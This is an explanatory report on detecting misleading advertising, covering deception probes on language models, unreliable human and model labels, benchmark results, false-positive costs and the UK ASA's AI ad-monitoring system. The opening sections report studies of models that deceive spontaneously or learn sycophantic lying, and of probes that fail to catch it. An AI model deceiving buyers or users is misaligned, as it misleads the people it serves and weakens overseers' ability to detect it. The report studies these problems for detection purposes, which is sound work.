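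Berger's models processed answers that someone else had prepared. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B write its own answers, giving it a fact and an incentive to hide that fact but no instruction to deceive. A probe trained on such answers detected 92.5% of fabrications and 77.1% of omissions. A probe trained on answers written under instructions to deceive detected only 16.4% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of the spontaneous omissions.

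Those last two figures overstate the failure because the probe also had to name the type of deception. A probe that only separated honest from deceptive replies reached 89% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a larger gap between instructed deception, where detection was near-perfect, and spontaneous deception, where scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.72. Spontaneous deception is more relevant to advertising, since nobody told El and Zou's models to mislead buyers.

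The labels are also less certain for omissions. Luikham used GPT-4.1 Mini to identify them, and it sometimes flagged replies for leaving out details that the user didn't need, which every short ad does. Luikham also planned to study distortion, perhaps the category closest to inflated praise, but struggled to get the model to produce spontaneous examples.

Adding subtler examples to the training data has not solved the problem. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, initially excluded omissions and exaggerations because the full truth behind them is often unavailable. When they later trained probes on each type, no type helped consistently, and a mixture of all types was never the best choice. Their test sets contained other kinds of lies, so the results don't show how well the probes would recognize exaggeration.

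Training a model to sell could also make its false claims harder to detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that training a model to be a chat assistant moves its internal representation of *sycophantic* lying, or telling users what they want to hear, further from those of other kinds of falsehood. A probe trained on ordinary lies might therefore miss falsehoods that a model learned to tell to win approval.

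Probes often detect true but misleading statements better than chance, but less well and less dependably than they detect lies, and none of these experiments used ads. Berger proposes a more direct approach of probing what the model represents its listener as believing and comparing that with what it represents as true. For the used car, the model would represent both the starting problem and a buyer who thinks the car starts fine. This approach would fit paltering much better than a truth probe does, but Berger did not test it.

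### Who could use such a probe

The generator's operator could run the probe, because it can record the model's activations while it writes or rerun the same model on the same prompt later. A company that runs its own listing tool could compare the probe's scores before and after the model's sales training, and search for an undisclosed defect when the probe flags an ad. Sellers who use the tool and regulators who find the ad online see only the finished text, so they can't run the probe.

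A regulator could run the ad through a different, openly available model. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they replayed other models' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed its activations. But their transcripts included the tool results that contradicted the agents' reports, whereas an ad contains only the seller's side. The activations would also belong to the second model, so they would not reveal what the generator knew. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly points out that an internal feature tracking whether any given statement is true depends entirely on the monitoring model's own knowledge.

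Under consumer law, whether an ad is misleading generally depends on its effect on buyers, so even a perfect measure of the generator's intent would not show whether the ad misleads. A generator that believes a plastic case is silicone can still mislead every reader, and one that tries to hide a defect may fail because nobody takes its wording seriously.

Intent can still be evidence of materiality, but the FTC looks at the seller's intent, and a probe measures only the model's internal states. The probe's score would be better evidence of the seller's intent if the seller had seen the warning and published the ad anyway.

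## Why ordinary promotion gets flagged

A probe may flag an ad that describes a watch case as "made from high-quality materials" even if the case outlasts its rivals. People disagree about whether such phrases mislead, so developers build and test probes on examples with unreliable labels. Honest ads also resemble misleading ones and far outnumber them, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

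### Ten readers, one reply

To check their LLM judge, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people and gave each of them one reply from an AI assistant and the definition of one category, such as paltering. Ten people judged each combination of 30 replies and four categories. Krippendorff's alpha compares how often people disagreed about the same reply with how often they would disagree by chance:

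alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

People judging paltering agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (alpha = 0.11). If half of all answers were "yes", two people judging the same reply would disagree 44.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two answers picked at random.

The judge's score is the share of replies on which the judge gave the same answer as most of the ten people, with ties counted as "yes". The last column shows how many matches would occur by chance, calculated from the chance-corrected scores that Liang and colleagues report.

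| Category | Alpha among people | Judge matched the majority | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 70% | 49% |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 70% | 51% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 90% | 51% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 83% | 79% |

The judge did well on unverified claims. Its score of 83% on weasel words is much less impressive, because most replies got the same answer and chance alone would give 79%, a difference of about one reply in 30.

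With agreement this low, the majority itself is partly an accident of who took part. A standard formula estimates how closely the share of "yes" answers from one panel of ten would correlate with the share from another:

correlation = 10 × alpha / (1 + 9 × alpha)

This gives 0.55 for paltering and 0.24 for weasel words. A second panel might therefore have agreed with the judge on some of its apparent errors.

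The judge made no errors on replies where at least 80% of people agreed, but this result is hard to weigh because Liang and colleagues don't report how many replies were that clear. People would probably disagree about "high-quality materials." If six out of ten call the phrase misleading, a probe that doesn't flag it is scored as wrong, even though the other four people agree with it.

Participants may have disagreed partly because they read the user's question and the assistant's reply, but not the background facts the assistant had. A reader can hardly tell that praise for a fund's past returns is paltering without knowing that the fund is risky. People might agree more often if they also saw the product record.

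In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's verdict and reasoning before giving their own opinion. The majority agreed with the judge every time, and individuals agreed 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the category. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict probably influenced people. Similarly, if a company's employees read the probe's reasons before reviewing a flagged ad, they may confirm its false alarms along with its correct flags.

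### Rules, experts and second models

Written rules can make labelers more consistent. In their study of hype in grant applications, Batalo and colleagues found hardly any disagreement over words like "revolutionary", because their guidelines always counted such words as hype, whether or not they were accurate. One of the three annotators still looked for justified uses. Annotators often still disagreed about "latest" and "emerging" after discussing them, since those words can be either promotional or descriptive.

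Expertise helps too, but experts can agree on labels that are wrong. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese shopping sites, for products such as slimming aids and health supplements. Experts labeled them under rules based on Chinese advertising law. Three experts independently labeled the whole set, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.69 for texts and 0.75 for images, far above that of Liang and colleagues' participants.

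Yet those experts exactly matched the benchmark's official labels on only 57% of texts and 51% of images, so a probe that copied them perfectly would still get almost half the items wrong. The official labels came from a longer process. An expert's label stood if three leading AI models all gave the same answer. If not, the expert labeled the item again, and five experts settled any conflict that remained. Xu and colleagues argue that the high alpha dispels concerns about unreliable labels, but it shows only that the three experts agreed with each other.

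Labeling ads with a language model doesn't avoid the problem. *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to label legal risks in sponsored segments of YouTube videos, then had a second model, GPT-5.6-luna, label 504 of the videos independently. The two models chose the same set of risks for only 44.4% of them. GPT-5.4 found no misleading claim in 244 of the videos, but GPT-5.6-luna found one in 128 (52%) of those.

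A competition between detection systems used GPT-5.4's labels as the correct answers, so a system that agreed with GPT-5.6-luna would have appeared to flag far too often. Bertaglia and colleagues describe the labels as prompts for legal review, not as findings that anyone broke the law, and the labels are too unstable to support much more than that.

### Letting readers supply the label

A survey like Russo and colleagues' test of magazine ads can supply labels without asking anyone whether an ad is misleading. One group sees the ad and another sees a *control ad*, which is identical except for the disputed claim. The net result is the difference between the two groups in the share of people who hold the belief in question.

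*Best Practices for Materiality Surveys in False or Deceptive Advertising Cases*, a guide from IMS Legal Strategies, which sells such surveys to lawyers, recommends starting with open questions about the ad's message and gradually narrowing them, so that early questions don't suggest an answer. US courts have no fixed cutoff for survey results, but the guide cites a commentator who wrote that courts "almost always" accept a net result of 15% or more, and some have accepted less.

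In an invented example, 200 people see the pitch for the watch case with the phrase "made from high-quality materials", and 90 of them (45%) expect the case to outlast an ordinary one. Another 200 see the pitch without the phrase, and 50 of them (25%) expect the same. The net result is 45% − 25% = 20%, above 15%.

The sample is too small to be sure. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200) = 0.047

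so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 29%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 670 people in each group. And if the case really does outlast ordinary ones, the phrase has informed those extra readers, and a probe that flags it is wrong.

The control ad has to leave out the claim being tested, because a control that only qualifies the claim can let a misleading ad pass. In the FTC's test of window ads, almost as many people took 47% savings to be typical with the boxed disclosure as without it. If a researcher used the disclosure version as the control, the net result would be about 2%, and the ad would pass even though nearly half of its readers thought such savings were typical.

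Surveying 400 people about each of 100,000 ads isn't feasible, but a few hundred ads labeled by survey would make a much better test set for a probe than ads labeled by a panel. The net percentage also gives more information than a yes-or-no label, because it shows whether a phrase misleads an additional 3% of readers or an additional 20%. A probe could learn to predict that percentage.

### Ads that differ in one detail

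Even with better labels, a probe can score well by learning features that are common in bad ads, such as loud colors, big promises and certain product types. It will then flag honest ads that share those features. Hard negatives expose this shortcut because they have the same features but no violation.

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, built a benchmark from safety rules in four fields. The advertising part starts from 126 ASA rulings. Image generators turned each case into ten pictures of an offending ad. To make the hard negatives, the researchers corrected only the element that broke the rule and kept the rest of the picture as close to the original as possible. They deleted something forbidden, added something required, swapped an object for a similar but acceptable one, or reversed a detail such as an object's position.

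For example, a hard negative for Nike's "Sustainable Materials" ad might keep the shirt and layout but change the words to "At least 75% recycled material". A probe that reacts to green-sounding sportswear ads would flag both versions.

Kim and colleagues gave eight leading models the rules and the images and asked for the violations. They report recall and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

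F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't raise it much by flagging everything.

| Model | Recall, % | F1, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 96.7 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 91.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.3 | 63.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.8 | 63.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6 | 61.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 69.5 | 60.9 |
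| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.8 | 44.6 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro found almost every violation, but its F1 was much lower than its recall, which usually means many false alarms. Precision can't be calculated from these two numbers, because Kim and colleagues describe the recall as per violation and the F1 as per case. A comparison with GPT-5.4 also suggests many false alarms, though less precisely. Gemini's recall was 26 points higher, but its F1 was only 9 points higher.

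These scores also cover more than deception, since only about 45% of the violations in the advertising part fall under misleading advertising. The rest concern matters such as gambling, alcohol and offensive content. The benchmark also can't include the hardest negative, the same ad from a seller who has evidence for its claims. An ad that promises "high-quality materials" looks identical whether or not the claim is supported, so no image test can measure whether a probe can distinguish the two cases.

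### Turning a rule into separate conditions

Xu and colleagues' benchmark includes violating ads that sellers had disguised with misspellings, similar-sounding words, euphemisms or cropped pictures. These are the reverse of hard negatives, which are honest ads that look like violations. A probe has to respond to faint hints to catch the disguised ads, and honest ads can contain similar hints.

In 79 of the 100 GPT-4o errors that Xu and colleagues examined, the model had identified the relevant content but missed or misinterpreted the rule that applied. Making the categories clearer by merging overlapping ones raised GPT-4.1's rate of exactly correct answers on texts from 32% to 54%, even though the instructions became several times longer and the number of possible labels grew from about five to 26. Some of that gain may come from the merged task being easier. These percentages describe only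 difficult cases, because the researchers excluded every sample on which all their models gave the same answer, so they don't show how much ordinary promotion the models would flag.

Kim and colleagues went further by turning each rule into explicit conditions, which they call *rule compilation*. One model splits the rule into simpler statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". A second model scores the split and explains any mistakes so the first can revise it. They repeat this until each statement concerns one object, one piece of text or one relation between two objects. Other programs then find the objects and read the text in each ad, and ordinary code combines the answers.

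A gambling rule in the UK's advertising code shows how this works. Before 2022, the question was whether an ad appealed more to children than to adults. The revised rule compiles to

violation = (character OR text OR whole ad appeals strongly to under-18s) AND NOT (advertiser took mitigating steps)

A casino ad with a cartoon mascot passed the old test but fails the new one. Updating the probe requires compiling the new wording, not retraining a model. The "not" matters for over-flagging because it gives an exception its own check. A model that judges the rule as a whole may overlook the exception.

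Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small Google model, scored an F1 of 57.1% and a recall of 57.5% on the ads when given the rules directly. Rule compilation raised F1 to 74.9% and recall to 69.8%. Another method, which checks uncertain answers by comparing several attempts, had a higher recall of 73.4% but an F1 of only 57.4%. This suggests that rule compilation helps largely by preventing false alarms.

The small model with compiled rules also had a higher F1 than Gemini 3.0 Pro without them, but it missed about 30% of violations, compared with Gemini's 3%. A regulator looking for every offender might still prefer Gemini, while a shopping site that blocks whatever it flags might prefer the small model with the rules.

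Kim and colleagues measured false alarms directly only for social-media content. When an image was paired with a rule that did not apply to it, the model given the full rules wrongly found a violation 12.1% of the time. For the rule on dangerous organizations, the figure was 52.8%. Rule compilation cut the overall rate to 2.0%. The researchers suggest that describing harm in a rule predisposes a model to find it. A prompt about "deceptive practices" might similarly lead a model to flag an honest ad, though nobody has tested this on the advertising images.

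The method has trouble with vague words. In the advertising rules, 86% of compilation errors were statements containing terms such as "large", "small" or "many". Conditions that the compiler had left out were easier to fix. Restoring one to the rule on undisclosed advertising raised the rule's F1 from 1.3% to 100%. But splitting a rule about quality into smaller questions eventually leads to "Is this material high-quality?", which further splitting can't resolve.

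### Two misleading ads in a hundred

Suppose a shopping site screens 100,000 ads, of which 2,000 (2%) are misleading and 98,000 are acceptable. A probe with 80% recall finds 1,600 of the misleading ads.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 1% | 1,600 | 980 | 62% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, three of every four flagged ads are acceptable. Benchmarks can obscure this because they contain so many violations. Kim and colleagues' benchmark has about 24,000 violating images and 10,000 acceptable ones across its four fields. With that mixture, a probe with 80% recall and the same 5% false-positive rate would have 97% precision.

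Gray-area phrases could account for many of the wrong flags. If 5% of the acceptable ads use a phrase like "high-quality materials" and the probe flags half of those ads, that alone produces 2,450 wrong flags, which is more than the number of misleading ads on the whole site.

The difference between a 5% and a 1% false-positive rate is therefore important, but small tests can't detect it. El and Zou's ten acceptable pitches, for example, are far too few. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 acceptable ads without a false alarm. Those ads should include gray-area phrases about as often as real ads do, since a test of plain product descriptions would underestimate the rate.

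### Where to set the threshold

For a probe that produces a score, the right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the chance that an ad with a given score is misleading, F the cost of blocking an acceptable ad, and M the cost of letting a misleading one through. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a wrongly blocked watch-case ad costs the seller $20 in lost sales, and a misleading one costs its buyers $180. The site should then block ads that have more than a 10% chance of being misleading. For a medical device that could do $1,980 of harm, the threshold falls to 1%. For a snack that could do $5 of harm, it rises to 80%, which fits the FTC's greater caution about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often. (All of these amounts are invented.)

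The formula works only if p is a real probability for the ads being checked. A probe trained on equal numbers of misleading and acceptable ads might give an ad a score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. On a site where 2% of ads mislead, those odds must be multiplied by 2/98, which gives 4 to 49. The probability is then about 7.5%, below the 10% threshold despite the high score.

A site can also ask the seller for evidence. Suppose this costs $5 in staff and seller time and always settles the matter. Asking is cheaper than letting the ad run if p × $180 is more than $5, or p is above 2.8%. It is cheaper than blocking if (1 − p) × $20 is more than $5, or p is below 75%. The site should therefore pass ads below 2.8%, block those above 75% and ask for evidence on those in between. It would ask the seller of the watch-case ad with a probability of 7.5%.

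The table applies these costs to the 100,000 ads. The stricter probe has a lower false-positive rate but also lower recall, as usually happens with a higher threshold.

| Policy | Honest sellers affected | Misleading ads missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | None | 2,000 | $360,000 |
| Block every flag (80% recall, 5% false positives) | 4,900 blocked | 400 | $170,000 |
| Block every flag (50% recall, 1% false positives) | 980 blocked | 1,000 | $199,600 |
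| Ask about every flag (80% recall, 5% false positives) | 4,900 questioned | 400 | $104,500 |

The stricter probe has better precision but costs more here because each missed ad is so expensive. If blocking an honest ad cost $100, the stricter probe would be cheaper, at $278,000 compared with $562,000 for the looser one, which would then cost more than no screening. Asking for evidence is the cheapest option in the table because an honest seller who is wrongly flagged has to do some paperwork but doesn't lose the ad.

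Asking the seller for evidence won't always settle whether a claim is misleading. A manufacturer's specification can prove that a case is silicone, but "high-quality materials" sets no standard for the evidence to meet. The site could instead ask for evidence of what the phrase leads buyers to expect, for example that the case lasts longer than others at its price.

A probe can also allow models to decline to answer, but they may not use the option even when they should. GPT-5.4 labeled only 28 of 3,360 YouTube videos "insufficient context", although the researchers had been unable to confirm for 1,208 of the 3,360 that the linked sales page belonged to the product in the segment. A more dependable rule would be to send an ad to a person whenever two judges disagree. On the question of misleading claims alone, the two models that Bertaglia and colleagues used disagreed about at least a quarter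 of the videos, so reviewing every disagreement would take a large staff.

### What over-flagging costs honest sellers

*R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reports that moderation of online advertising leads to millions of rejections a day. Advertisers struggle to understand the rules, and human labelers apply them inconsistently. The researchers built a system that rewrites the offending sentences in a video ad so that the ad can run.

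Rewriting an ad to get it past a detector can also damage the ad. When the researchers trained their model only to get ads past the platform's detector, the share of ads that passed rose from 83% to 90%, but the model changed an average of 11.3 sentences per ad, up from 7.7. When they also rewarded it for small, coherent changes, the average fell to 7.5 sentences and 86% of ads passed.

Misleading exaggeration was by far the hardest violation to fix. The final system's rewrites passed 94% to 99% of the time for claims involving statistics, absolutes or superlatives, but only 76% of the time for exaggeration. The platform's own detector decided what passed, so the 24% that failed may still have been misleading, or the detector may have been flagging acceptable enthusiasm.

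One of the platform's categories could also discourage honest detail. Chen and colleagues define "quantitative claims" as claims that cite specific data, such as that a course has helped 5,000 students pass an exam. The definition has no exception for true numbers, though the full policies do contain exemptions. A seller with records of all 5,000 students could get the ad approved by replacing the number with "many students", which is harder for a buyer to check.

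### What tolerance costs buyers

A site could avoid most false alarms by letting all vague praise through. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 ads use phrases like "high-quality materials", and 5% of these (500 ads) are misleading because the product is poor. Letting them all through would miss a quarter of the site's misleading ads and cost buyers $90,000. Asking all 10,000 sellers for evidence would cost $50,000. With these figures, asking costs less than letting the ads through if more than 2.8% of them are misleading.

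If vague praise always passes, the misleading share is unlikely to stay constant. A seller who can't prove that a case lasts five years can call it "high-quality" and attract some of the same buyers. Sellers who do have proof then gain less by publishing it, because a specific number might prompt an inquiry and the vague phrase won't. If a company also uses the probe to filter a generator's training pitches, "silicone" will disappear from the training data wherever the record doesn't support it. "High-quality materials" will remain, and it will spread whenever buyers prefer it.

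## How a regulator screens advertising at scale

The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system, which led to the rulings against Nike, Superdry and Lacoste, uses AI to search online advertising for likely breaches of the ASA's rules. The ASA developed the system in-house and has published error rates for two of its uses, which give some idea of how a probe performs on real ads.

### From capture to action

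Suppose a hotel pays for a search ad that calls its rooms "eco-friendly". According to the ASA's briefing note and the six-step diagram in ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, the ad would go through the following stages. (CAP, the Committees of Advertising Practice, writes the UK's advertising codes.)

1. **Capture.** The system collects the ad from a search engine, along with ads from social media and other websites. It uses public sources, the ASA's own tools and proprietary datasets.
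2. **Filtering.** Machine-learning models pick out ads on a particular topic, such as environmental claims.
3. **Flagging.** A model marks ads that may break a rule and explains the possible problem. Language models increasingly do this work.
4. **Expert review.** Each week, ASA staff receive an organized list of these ads with the explanations, and decide which ones need action.
5. **Action.** Staff ask the advertiser to change or withdraw the ad, and may open a formal investigation or ask a platform to take the ad down. What they learn goes back into the system.

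A formal investigation cost an average of £1,227 in 2025, compared with £325 for an informal one, according to the ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives*. The ASA therefore has good reason to reserve formal rulings for questions that will come up again.

### What 60 million scans produced

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ads or potential ads processed | 28 million | 59.6 million |
| Ads amended or withdrawn | 33,903 | 22,383 |
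| Of those, not for prescription-only medicines | 2,475 | 399 |
| Published rulings that began with the system | 41 of 280 | 68 of 298 |

The 2024 figures come from ASA and CAP's *2024 Annual Report* and the ASA's *Performance against our 2024 objectives*. The ASA's annual report for 2025 rounds 59.6 million to "nearly 60 million", but a page on its website gives "more than 60 million", which is slightly too high. The 2025 performance document gives 28 million as the figure for 2023 in one place and for 2025 in another. Both must be misprints, because the system processed only 3 million ads in 2023.

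The number of ads scanned more than doubled in 2025, while the number amended or withdrawn fell by a third. These totals include ads the ASA learned of through complaints, although 94% of the 2024 total came from proactive work with the system.

About 98% of the ads amended or withdrawn in 2025 were for prescription-only medicines. UK rules forbid advertising these medicines to the public, so a filter only has to recognize the medicine, not judge whether the ad is accurate. Rulings in July 2025 made this easier by establishing that phrases such as "weight-loss injections", or pictures of injection devices, can count as references to such a medicine even if the ad doesn't name it.

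The remaining 399 ads are a better guide to the system's effect on other kinds of advertising, including misleading claims. That number depends partly on which projects the ASA ran, so its 84% fall from 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that advertisers improved. The 2024 total included ads for mini heaters, vapes and cosmetic surgery abroad.

### Six thousand alcohol ads

The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence about the system, from a trial on alcohol advertising. The system collected nearly 6,000 paid ads from one month in early 2025. The ads were for alcoholic drinks, alcohol-free alternatives, and related products and venues. A language model then checked the text and images of each ad against the whole alcohol section of the advertising code, whereas earlier projects had searched for specific problems.

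The prompt contained the rules, examples from past alcohol rulings, and other principles ASA experts use to assess such ads. The model had to flag ads likely to break a rule and give its reasons. Experts then reviewed every flagged ad and checked a sample of the unflagged ads, which the ASA needed to estimate recall.

The ASA put precision at about 40% and recall at about 65%. It did not publish the number of flags, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Experts judged 101 ads likely to break the rules, so if the two rates refer only to such ads, the model flagged about 250. But the ASA defined precision as the share of flags that identified "possible breaches", which may include borderline ads. If they are included, the estimate rises to about 390 flags, because likely breaches and borderline ads each made up about 2% of the total, or about 240 ads together.

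| | Likely breaches only | Borderline ads included |
|---|---|---|
| Problem ads among 6,000 | 155 | 240 |
| Correctly flagged | 101 | 156 |
| Missed | 54 | 84 |
| Wrongly flagged | 152 | 234 |
| False-positive rate | 2.6% | 4.1% |

Both columns exclude the alcohol-free ads, which the ASA assessed separately. It does not say how many there were. On either estimate, the model saved experts a great deal of work, because they had to read only about 4% to 7% of the ads, plus the sample.

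The recall figure is less certain than the precision figure. Only about 1% to 1.5% of the unflagged ads would have been problem ads, and the ASA doesn't give the size of its sample. If experts had checked 200 unflagged ads and found three problems, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 39% to 90%.

The ASA reported that 96% of ads for alcoholic drinks very likely complied. The full report gives the borderline share as 2%, plus or minus about one percentage point, while the ASA's announcement and annual report give 1%. The 2% figure fits better, because 96%, 2% and 2% add up to 100%. Ads for alcohol-free products did much worse, with potential problems in about 48% of them. Nearly all of the ads with potential problems lacked a clear statement of alcohol content, which the code requires even for drinks with 0.5% alcohol or less.

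### Where the alcohol model struggled

The ASA did not break down false alarms by rule, but it reported very strong results on "more definitive" rules and more difficulty with those that require context or subjective judgment. The borderline ads suggest which rules were more difficult. Some hinted that alcohol was essential to enjoying an event or led to confidence or attractiveness. Others had images that might appeal to children or encourage irresponsible drinking.

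The report includes five mock-ups based on real flagged ads. One describes a drink as "Gentle on the Waistline", which the model flagged as an unauthorized health claim, and experts agreed. Another promises "The night of your life" alongside flying underwear and a cartoon animal. The model flagged it for linking alcohol to social and sexual success and for possibly appealing to children, and experts thought it needed further investigation. They also found at least some cause for concern in the other three, so none of the five examples is a false alarm, although false alarms made up about 60% of the flags.

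Checking every rule at once probably added to the false alarms. The code has 17 numbered rules for alcoholic drinks, not counting the separate ones for alcohol-free alternatives. If checking each rule wrongly flagged 0.2% of acceptable ads, and these errors were independent, checking all 17 would wrongly flag about 3.3%.

The ASA planned to add its experts' feedback and more of its published guidance to the prompts, and to prioritize ads likely to cause more harm or reach more people. It also planned to try newer models and more advanced prompts, and to link ads from the same campaign so that reviewers could see them together. Linking ads would help with cases like Papa John's slogan, whose meaning depended on the ads around it.

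Much of this trial tested whether a model can recognize claims that are forbidden even if true, rather than claims that are misleading. For example, an alcohol ad can't make claims about weight control, so the model didn't need to know anything about the drink to flag one. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) said that claims that require evidence may be harder for AI to assess.

### Five breaches in 140,000 airline ads

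In 2023, the ASA ruled against environmental claims by three airlines, including Lufthansa's "Fly more sustainably" and Etihad's "a conscious choice for the planet". The ASA's *Clearing the air using AI to monitor sustainability claims* describes how it then used the system to look for similar claims in other air travel ads. Among about 140,000 ads, the ASA found only five that failed to follow the rulings, all from one advertiser, which promptly removed them.

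That is one breach in 28,000 ads. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would have flagged about 1,400 acceptable ads along with those five. At the rates estimated for the alcohol model, it would have flagged between 3,600 and 5,700 acceptable ads. If experts had time to read only 500 flagged ads, the false-positive rate could be no higher than about 0.35%. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be below 0.004%.

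A filter can come much closer to such rates if it looks for a few known phrases, but it may then miss the same idea in different words. The ASA didn't report checking unflagged airline ads, so the true number of breaches could be higher than the five it found. Even if the filter had missed nine breaches out of ten, only about 50 ads in 140,000 would have broken the rulings. The finding that few ads used the known phrases is therefore fairly secure, but it doesn't show that airlines had stopped implying the same thing in new ways.

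A broader search found more problems. For the ASA's *Environmental claims in travel agent ads* (2025), the system searched 362,000 ads from major travel agents for words such as "green", "planet" and "eco", and found 319 with environmental claims. Experts judged 213 of these (67%) likely to break the rules. The ASA's announcement of these results, *Environmental claims by travel agents*, gives 329 ads and 56% instead. The 56% must be a mistake, since 213 is 65% of 329. Only the full report's figures are consistent with one another.

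Likely breaches were about 16 times as common in the travel-agent search as in the airline search. Some of the difference may reflect the rulings' effect on airlines, but the searches also differed in scope. The airline search covered claims like those the ASA had already banned, while the travel-agent search covered environmental claims in general.

### When a ruling settles what a phrase means

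Experts upheld about two-thirds of the travel-agent claims, compared with about 40% of the alcohol model's flags. A simple keyword search did well because the ASA had already decided how to treat many of the words. The ASA treats an unqualified "eco-friendly" or "sustainable" as an absolute claim that needs strong evidence, so once the search finds the word, the main thing left to check is whether the ad qualifies it.

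The same cycle can extend to new phrases. In December 2025, the travel-agent report listed "eco resort" and "eco lodge" as problematic claims. The following September, the ASA ruled against ads by Thomas Cook and Loveholidays that its monitoring had found. According to Jusufi (2026), the ASA found that calling properties "Eco Resorts" or "Eco Hotels" didn't make clear why they were environmentally friendly. The ASA can now use its system to search for these names and be much more confident that a match is a problem.

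The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2026) later measured how much easier fixed wording is to find. The system looked for environmental claims in 7.7 million Google and website banner ads. One model removed ads without an environmental theme, a language model identified the claims in the rest, and a final step classified each claim as absolute or comparative. The ASA did not judge whether the ads broke any rules.

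The system flagged 61,000 ads, with a precision of about 87% and a recall of about 63%. It found 93% of ads containing "plastic free" and 88% of those containing "biodegradable". The ASA attributed the lower overall recall to ambiguous wording such as "ethical" or "save money on energy bills", which may or may not imply an environmental benefit. If half of all environmental claims were explicit and the system found 90% of those, it would have found only 36% of the others.

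If the overall rates hold for the whole collection, the ASA's system missed about 31,000 ads with environmental claims. Those ads probably use vague wording more often than the flagged ones, so the published totals may make environmental advertising look more explicit than it is. The ASA found that about three-quarters of claims were absolute, but that figure covers only the claims its system detected.

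A seller whose ad attracts attention for calling a case "eco-friendly" could switch to "thoughtfully made". That phrase may leave buyers with a similar impression, but a filter built around past rulings is unlikely to flag it until someone notices the phrase and finds out how buyers understand it. A regulator could find such phrases early by having experts regularly read a random sample of unflagged ads. The experts would find few breaches per hour of work, but the regulator could also use their results to estimate how much the filter misses.

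### Claims made for AI assistants

In August 2026, the ASA again addressed new wording in advertising by publishing *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, its guidance on ads for AI assistants. The guidance applies existing rules to these products, largely by comparing their ads with older cases. The ASA had already used the monitoring system to collect 16,000 paid ads for *AI as a Marketing Term*, its study of how advertisers use the term "AI".

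The ASA may treat vague promises about "productivity" as puffery or opinion, just as it considered a car insurance ad's claim that a policy "really solves your problems" an obvious exaggeration. But an ad promising that an assistant will earn money with little effort resembles the unrealistic earnings claims for multi-level marketing that the ASA has ruled misleading.

Advertisers need evidence for claims about specific abilities. If they claim that an app calculates the nutritional content of a meal from a photo, they must be able to show that it does so accurately. An ad can also mislead by omission, for example by not making clear that the app scans a photo for free but charges for the advice. The ASA recommends against implying that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, and strongly discourages claims that such a service is suitable for emergencies.

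A language model could receive these precedents in its prompt, as the alcohol model did, but it would have to choose the right one. "Really solves your problems" is an obvious exaggeration in an ad for car insurance, but some readers might take it as a promise of treatment in an ad for a mental-health chatbot. A model that had learned to treat the phrase as puffery would clear the chatbot ad, which deserves a closer look, so a ruling on wording is safest to reuse for similar products.

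The guidance covers only advertising claims about the assistants, because the advertising code doesn't apply to the products themselves. An ad for a chatbot that gives bad advice may therefore still comply with the code.

### How platforms and the FTC fit in

Platforms can stop an ad before anyone sees it, but their commitments to the ASA mostly apply after it has appeared. Under the ASA's Intermediary and Platform Principles, companies including Amazon Ads, Google, Meta and TikTok help make advertisers aware of the UK rules. They also swiftly remove ads from persistent offenders when CAP's compliance team notifies them, so the regulator has to find and judge the ads first.

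The ASA planned to turn these principles into a permanent framework in 2026. The law firm RPC noted in *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* that the ASA's own report did not set out the final obligations. Google and Meta have also made multi-year commitments to improve the ASA's access to their ad libraries, which should help it capture ads.

Platforms also run their own checks, but they leave much of the responsibility for accuracy to advertisers, as Amazon and Meta do with AI-written copy. When a platform blocks an ad by mistake, the seller can lose sales, while a false alarm at the ASA usually takes up a few minutes of an expert's time.

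The FTC would have more trouble than the ASA applying its interpretation of a phrase in one ad to another, because it interprets each ad as a whole. A filter could collect ads that make similar claims, but investigators would still have to determine how reasonable consumers would understand each ad and ask the seller for evidence. Explicit claims, such as a specific percentage saving, would be easier to screen this way.

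### Explaining a flag to the advertiser

An advertiser who has to change an ad will want to know why. The alcohol model produced a reason for each flag. Its explanation for flagging "Gentle on the Waistline" was good because it quoted the phrase, stated the implied claim about weight, and identified the kind of claim that the rules forbid.

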